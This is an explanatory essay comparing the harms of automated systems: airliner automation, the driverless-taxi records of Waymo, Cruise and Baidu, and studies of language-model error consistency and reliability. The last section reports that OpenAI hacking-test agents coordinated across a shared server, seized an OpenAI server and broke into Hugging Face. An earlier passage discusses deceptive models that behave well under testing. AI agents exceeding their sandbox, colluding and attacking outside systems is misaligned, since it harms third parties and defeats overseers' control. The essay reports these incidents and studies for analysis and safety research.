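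The best evidence for automation comes from the accidents those limits are meant to prevent. Over the last decade, generation 3 aircraft had 0.06 fatal losses of control per million flights, and generation 4 had none. This difference accounts for more than half of the 0.10 gap between their overall fatal accident rates.

The rate of fatal crashes in which a working aircraft hit the ground or water also fell, by 94% in 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights with both navigation computers and ground-warning systems grew from 68% to 99%. If such crashes happened only on flights without this equipment, and the rate among those flights stayed the same, the fall would have been 97%, so the equipment could explain nearly all of it. But a ground-warning system doesn't make an aircraft more autonomous, because it only warns pilots that they are about to hit something and leaves the decision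 to them.

The effect of better engines is harder to assess. Failures of engines and other components caused only 5% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025, so they can't explain much of the recent risk, but that figure doesn't measure how many accidents better engines had already prevented since the 1950s. Automation probably accounts for much of the fall in accident rates from generation 3 to generation 4, and for a smaller share of the far larger fall before that.

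### New accidents for old

Automation seems to have lowered the total harm while adding accidents that older aircraft could not have had, such as the Bangalore and MAX crashes. These new accidents are a small part of the total. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes on landing, and only one description mentions the autopilot. In that accident, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft then strayed from its altitude, and someone was seriously hurt.

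Airlines could accept this tradeoff because investigators find new kinds of failure fairly quickly, and aircraft designs stay the same long enough to fix them. Regulators take years to certify a design, and airlines then fly it for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash applies to thousands of similar aircraft. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Certification failed with the MAX because Boeing made MCAS much stronger and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know.

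Crews also report their near misses to people outside their airline. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but only United's pilots heard about it. NASA opened a confidential reporting system for the whole US industry in 1976. The practice still depends on investigators working promptly, and the airlines' association is worried about delays, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

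Finally, the machines have narrow tasks, such as holding an altitude or following a path to a runway. Engineers can list many of the ways such a system might fail and test for them before anyone flies with it. MCAS had one of the narrowest tasks, which shows that a narrow task doesn't prevent harm if nobody considers what happens when a sensor gives a wrong reading. But because its task was narrow, investigators could trace the fault to a few rules after 346 people had died, and Boeing could rewrite those rules.

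## Driverless taxis: fewer injuries and unfamiliar failures

Airliners became safer with two pilots still in the cockpit, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the controls, and it drives through streets full of people who never chose to deal with it. Cars run by Waymo, the largest US operator, injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is evidence against the idea that machines that make their own decisions generally do more harm than the people they replace.

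### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had three crashes in which someone died or was seriously injured, and Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

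The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which raises the benchmark for injuries by nearly half. Without that assumption, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 82% with it.

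| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
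| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death only | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts on the assumption that crashes are independent of each other and the benchmark is exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo improves on the benchmark least in rear-end crashes. This may be because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but the figures combine crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead with those in which a Waymo was hit from behind.

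The advantage has also lasted as the service grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far, and the reduction has barely changed. In the formula for expected harm, the number of unchecked actions rose greatly while the chance of harm per mile stayed at about a fifth of the human level.

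### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo designed this method and supplied the mileage, so the best check is an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. IIHS went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

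The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, which could exaggerate Waymo's advantage. Newer cars don't explain much of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Drunkenness and fatigue are harder to adjust for, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert. If sober, alert drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% advantage would shrink to about 64%.

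Taxis also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people inside to injure and adds miles a private driver would not have driven. Neither effect seems large enough to reverse the result. Airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car is carrying passengers, also fell by 82%. And even if a Waymo drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it would have about 36% as many injury crashes as the passengers would have had driving themselves.

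Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies, none of which publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate probably exaggerates the gap, because it includes minor bumps that people seldom report, such as backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. But if Tesla's software really is a weaker driver than Waymo's, the comparison is evidence against the idea that smarter machines cause more unexpected harm, since the less capable of two machines with similar freedom would be doing more harm.

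### Failures a careful driver would avoid

Crash rates leave out failures that don't involve a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) uses eleven crash types drawn from databases of human crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus without hitting anyone fits none of these types.

The worst known failure involved a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the Cruise car then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. It behaved as if it had detected a collision but not the person under it. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears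 the lane. The exact accident was bizarre, but anyone who had asked when pulling over would be dangerous might have thought of a person beneath the car. California regulators later fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about what had happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

A partly similar accident happened in Dallas in August 2026. A driver hit a man who was crossing the street and threw him into an empty Waymo coming the other way. The man later died. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) says Waymo reported that its car had detected the man and slowed, and that he touched its left rear at about 5 mph. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that police said the Waymo stopped. Brad Templeton, an industry veteran cited by EVwire, thinks the two accidents have little else in common. Still, Cruise's passengers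 and pedestrians had needed a car that notices when it has touched a person and stops.

Waymo's cars have failed at the more ordinary task of stopping for school buses. US drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. By late 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses that school year, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report. Waymo updated its software in November and announced a formal recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the update was enough.

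On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin again passed a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and that three others drove past. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, the worker replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a fifth vehicle followed.

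In this case the car had stopped correctly, and the human check undid the stop. More checking is not always safer, particularly when the checker is a thousand miles away and sees less than the car's sensors detect. Other incidents may have had other causes. The safety engineer Phil Koopman (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*) wrote when the investigation began that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Most of the violations had come after the update, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

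Other failures also happened in familiar situations. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets and the company suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A careful driver treats a dark traffic light as a stop sign and takes turns. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in Texas drove into a flooded stretch of road. A Waymo that detects such a flood on a faster road "may slow but not stop", according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

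Waymo's cars also had trouble on freeways. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software could not recognise some construction zones and closed ramps. In the autumn, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Two more recalls followed that month, each covering all 4,488 cars. One was about closed freeway lanes, and the other was about cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

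Driving manuals cover buses, floods, roadworks and police officers, so careful people could have foreseen trouble with all of them. The cars were not capable enough in situations where their makers had let them drive alone. Unlike the agent in the boat race, none of them found an ingenious plan that its makers had missed.

A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 may have done less harm than a human driver would have. The nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles near a school and into the car's path. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked, and the child reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). School Transportation News quotes Waymo's estimate that its car had slowed to under 6 mph at impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about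 14 mph. If that is right, the car struck with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. But the estimate assumes a human driver going just as fast, and a careful one might have driven more slowly past stopped vehicles near a school.

### One fault in every car

When a Waymo misreads a closed ramp, thousands of others may be prone to the same mistake, whereas one person's error tells us little about the next driver. Engineers call this kind of shared fault correlated failure. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, every car in the June recall had the fault.

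Driverless cars that run the same program can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road when the traffic lights go out. If each has a separate 1% chance of stalling, about ten will stall, and the chance of even 30 doing so is less than one in a million. If instead they share a program, and there is a 1% chance that it can't handle dark lights, then there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 stall and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but a thousand stalled cars can keep fire engines from reaching a fire, whereas ten scattered ones are a nuisance.

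On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody reported injuries, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles having hit stopped cars. Stopping is usually the safe choice when a single car can't handle a situation, but a designer who tests cars one at a time might never see what happens when many stop at once.

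Remote help can fail in the same way. Suppose a team can help 20 cars at once and each request takes a minute. That is plenty on a normal day, but if a power cut makes 500 cars request help at the same time, the last one will block its street for 25 minutes.

Shared software also lets a company repair many cars at once. Waymo could send its school-bus update to 3,067 cars, while nobody can update every human driver in Austin. But if the repair is inadequate, every car still has the fault. A shared fault can also justify restricting cars everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although California's order covered only that state.

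### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable result. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how far is enough. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

*e^(−r × n)*

This chance falls to 5% when *r × n* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *3/n*.

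Human drivers in the US have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to 1.1. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles to June 2026 is just short of that. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, it would have reached roughly 360 million by early December. That distance without a death would lower the bound to about 0.8.

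But the calculation applies only if the count is zero, and Waymo's count depends on which fatal crashes are included. Reyes lists three involving its cars. The records don't show that a Waymo caused any of them. Shaban reports that in January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back corner of a turning Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. The third was the crash in Dallas.

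If we count every fatal crash that involved a Waymo, there were two by the end of June, and the upper bound on the rate rises from *3/n* to about *6.3/n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That bound is twice the human figure, but the comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the human figure counts deaths and a single death often involves several vehicles. If we count only deaths that a Waymo caused, the total could be zero, at least for now. But the human benchmark would then have to leave out blameless drivers too, and it would take more miles to show that Waymo matches this lower benchmark. The national figure also includes rural highways and snow, while Waymo's record comes mostly from city streets in places with little snow.

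Even a very safe car could easily fail this test. If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 273 million miles. Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo can change its software overnight, whereas airlines fly one design for decades, so an old version's clean record is only indirect evidence about the next version's safety.

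Driverless taxis could not realistically drive enough miles to show how likely rare disasters are. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would kill about two people, and that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a bad update or a hacker gives every car the same dangerous command, killing 3,000 people. With these invented numbers, the risk adds an average of three deaths a year, more than the fleet could prevent by never having another fatal crash. Yet the fleet would have a 99% chance of going ten years without the disaster, and its crash statistics would look excellent during that time.

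The taxis are strong evidence that a machine acting alone can do much less harm on average than people do at a task like city driving. That task suits such a machine unusually well, because the machine can only steer, accelerate and brake, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, and its makers choose where it goes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo had tried freeways, a modest step beyond those streets, but had withdrawn from them by the end of November 2026.

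## Language models: are the errors of stronger models harder to predict?

Waymo chooses the streets its cars drive on, but a company that sells a language model has little control over what people ask the model to do. Customers decide where to rely on it, and to decide well they need some idea of where it will fail. Stronger models fail less often, but their remaining failures could still be hard to anticipate.

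### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can learn to subtract two. No such correction works for a scale that reads high one day and low the next. Statisticians call the repeating part of an error bias and the varying part variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both in language models, usually by giving a model the same question at least 30 times. They used the standard formula

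*error = bias² + variance*

and defined error incoherence as the share of the error that varies:

*error incoherence = variance / error*

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. Near 1, almost all of its error changes from one attempt to the next.

On a pass-or-fail test, error incoherence is the chance that a model that has just failed would pass on a new attempt. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is *1 − p*, its bias² is *(1 − p)²* and its variance is *p × (1 − p)*. Dividing the variance by the error gives the incoherence, *p*.

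The share doesn't show how much error there is. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error incoherence | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error that repeats | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Error that varies | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The stronger model's errors are twice as incoherent, yet it has only half as much erratic error as the weaker one.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged. Averaging six answers would reduce the stronger model's error in the table from 0.10 to 0.05, and the weaker model's from 0.40 to 0.30. But this works only for answers, and can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

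### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable models will fail. The errors of a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show up as bias, while a model that fails erratically would cause something more like industrial accidents. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

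The clearest result is that a model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true of software repair tasks on which the model took more actions.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. This is better evidence that long reasoning makes a model erratic, but it isn't proof, because some wrong answers may take more steps to justify, whichever model is reasoning. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

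The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their errors were also less incoherent, but on the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, and the results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

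Some of that rise may come from how incoherence is calculated. A model that always fails a test has an incoherence of 0. If a larger model passes the test half the time, its incoherence is 0.5, even though it is more useful.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the bottom of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. They started each model at 4,096 new points and let it take 2,048 steps by itself. Larger models followed the correct path for longer and ended closer to the bottom. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. But these models always chose their most likely next step, so the variance was between starting points, not between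 repeated attempts at the same task.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to what the researchers concluded from it. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The researchers' definition makes this model extremely incoherent, though it is almost always right and could be very good at pursuing a goal its makers never wanted. The definition would also count a rock as coherent, because a rock always does the same thing.

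The post also disputes the finding on size. In most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed about the same as models got larger, and even Gemma 3 became less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions. In the downhill experiment, the small models missed the bottom because they couldn't reach it. The post argues that this reveals almost nothing about a highly capable model with a different goal.

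A co-author of the study replied under the post that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for a hastily written blog post about the study but defended the paper. He argued that more intelligent systems made more incoherent errors in two of the three main comparisons of size or intelligence, and that the effect of task length was "extremely robust".

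Those two comparisons are weak support. One was the downhill experiment, whose largest model was thousands of times smaller than the largest Qwen3. The other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed smarter to one group seemed less coherent to the other. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues fairly describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent".

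The LessWrong post also argues that the study assumes away deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to do harm. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model starts doing harm, but if it behaves well throughout the tests, there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

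Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines errors with different causes. A model may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. To test for forgetting, the post proposes repeating the key instruction just before the model decides. If the error disappears, forgetting was the cause. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the incoherence, but it does not report running this test. If the prediction is right, people could anticipate many of these errors from the length of the task and prevent them with little effort.

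### What people expect after seeing one answer

Error incoherence measures how well one attempt predicts the next, not whether people can anticipate an error. An error can be repeatable and still come as a surprise. Nobody had suspected KataGo's weakness, yet it repeatedly lost its rings of stones to opponents who knew how to attack them.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to learn. Given one pair in which people had changed their minds and one in which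 they hadn't, the small model could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

The researchers give an example of how a more capable model can make more mistakes. Two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do calculus with several variables but not the easier kind with one. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If this user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it makes no mistakes. They give the second model all 300, and it gets the 100 single-variable calculus questions wrong.

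To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations would match their answers. The score for one question is

*y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)*

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is a person's confidence that it will be correct, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% confident has an *α* of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest average possible, so a perfect match scores 1. Three of the models show the pattern:

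| Model | Relies on it at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty but lowest when the penalty was large. Vafa and colleagues concluded that large models can give people false confidence.

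The differences in the last column are small, however, and the scores don't show that GPT-4, the stronger model, gives fewer wrong answers than Alpaca. When *α* is 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the answers a model gets wrong. That is about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, so people would be almost equally overconfident about both. But in an invented example where GPT-4 gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong, people would wrongly trust about 12 of GPT-4's answers and 37 of Alpaca's. GPT-4 would do more harm only if people used it for many more questions, or for questions where a mistake is more serious, as the calculus example suggests they might.

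The confidence levels were also estimates by the small language model, and the survey participants had seen just one answer from an unnamed model. People who use a model every day probably learn more about its weaknesses.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models had to add numbers, unscramble words, name cities, answer science questions and reformat information. The researchers asked people how hard the questions looked, and sorted each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant. They counted an answer as avoidant if the model refused, hedged or wrote something that didn't answer the question.

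As a user would expect, stronger models gave more correct answers, and models made more errors on questions that looked harder. But most of the improvement came on hard questions, and models still failed some very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct in any of the five areas, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 did better on science questions, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give 3,913 plus 92 as an example of a sum a model might get wrong. A person who has watched the model add two 50-digit numbers would have no reason to check that answer.

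Zhou and colleagues also found that by GPT-4, models had almost stopped avoiding questions and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a later one answers 60 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The later model is twice as accurate but also gives twice as many wrong answers. The study also found that models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

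Checking the answers didn't make up for this. In a second study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even to questions they recognised as hard. They were reliable only on easy sums and on many of the scrambled words, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. Most participants weren't experts, and a geographer would presumably catch more of the wrong answers about cities.

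Zhou and colleagues blame training as well as capability. Developers had trained models to do well on tests and to sound helpful, and human raters often marked down answers that hedged. Developers could reward a model for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, or add a second program that blocks doubtful answers. As with reward hacking, training seems to matter at least as much as size.

Both 2024 studies are now out of date, since the strongest model in either was GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. Those examples show that the faults persisted, but not how common they were.

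### Reliability in newer agents

More recently, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. All 15 predate the models that companies released in autumn 2026.

To measure overall reliability, they ran each task repeatedly and checked whether the result, the steps and the cost stayed the same. They also rephrased instructions, renamed parts of the software the agents used, made tools fail, and compared each agent's stated confidence with its actual success. Over the two years, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly. The main developers' models all had similar scores.

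One part of this measure can make progress look like a failure. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of its results as

*(2p − 1)²*

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. So an agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time drops from 1 to 0. If each new model brings more tasks into this middle range, average consistency can stay flat while the agents get better at every task. The formula can't explain the whole result, because the tests of confidence and of changed conditions don't use it.

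The study shows a growing gap between what agents can do and how far people can depend on them, though it doesn't show that stronger agents are less reliable than weaker ones. People tend to hand over work based on what an agent can do, and a short trial won't necessarily reveal how often it fails. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of completing five trial tasks in a row, but the chance is 59% for one that succeeds 90% of the time and 95% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. The 99% agent would still fail about ten times in the next thousand tasks, and its owner would probably have seen no failures when deciding how closely to check it.

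### Can developers forecast what a model will do?

When developers keep the same methods and add data and computing, a model's average error at predicting text is easy to forecast because it usually falls along a smooth curve. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities don't follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The small versions' results alone gave little reason to expect that the largest could add.

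Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q¹⁰*:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
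|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Models gradually get better at producing single digits, even though their ability to produce whole answers seems to appear suddenly. A developer who had tracked single digits could have predicted the apparent jump.

This helps forecasting, but the jump is still real, because a customer needs the whole sum to be right, just as an attacker needs every step of a break-in to work. To forecast the jump, the developer also has to know beforehand which gradual measure to track. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities still appeared abruptly under smoother scoring, once a model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. So scoring explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

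Several researchers on the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues have also called for research on "predictable AI", which would judge a system partly by how well people can predict its results. They propose, among other things, training a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate whether a model will succeed at a task before it tries. The user could then avoid giving the model tasks it is likely to fail. The assessor doesn't need to be able to do the task itself.

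A model can be in use for months before anyone sees a rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every million queries on average, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but the first million queries from the public have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Greater use can therefore lead to surprises even if the model doesn't change.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from a small sample. They measured the probability that each test query would draw out the behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, and looked at the most dangerous queries in the sample. As the number of queries *n* grows, the highest probability *p* tends to follow

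*−ln p = c / nᵏ*

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then predicts that the worst in 10,000 will succeed about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50.

The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests that forecast only the most dangerous query, 72% were that close, but the typical error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the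 time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is crude, but a developer can still use it to judge whether to expect a behaviour in the first week or not for years. The method assumes that the public's queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold when people find new uses for a model or new ways to attack it. It also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance, as Jones and colleagues did when they counted recipes for chlorine gas.

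## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Developers can forecast a rare behaviour only if somebody has thought of it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it expected them to attack the practice targets it gave them. About 700 agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. These capable agents, acting on their own, harmed an outside company in a way OpenAI didn't expect, although agents in the same test had taken control of one of OpenAI's own servers about two weeks earlier.

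The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI also published a technical report.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal server.

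Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets were impossible for this reason. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models must have solved at least 70 tasks in ways the developers didn't intend.

### From a request for help to an attack

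Late on 8 July, one agent concluded in its written reasoning that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the shared server, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments.

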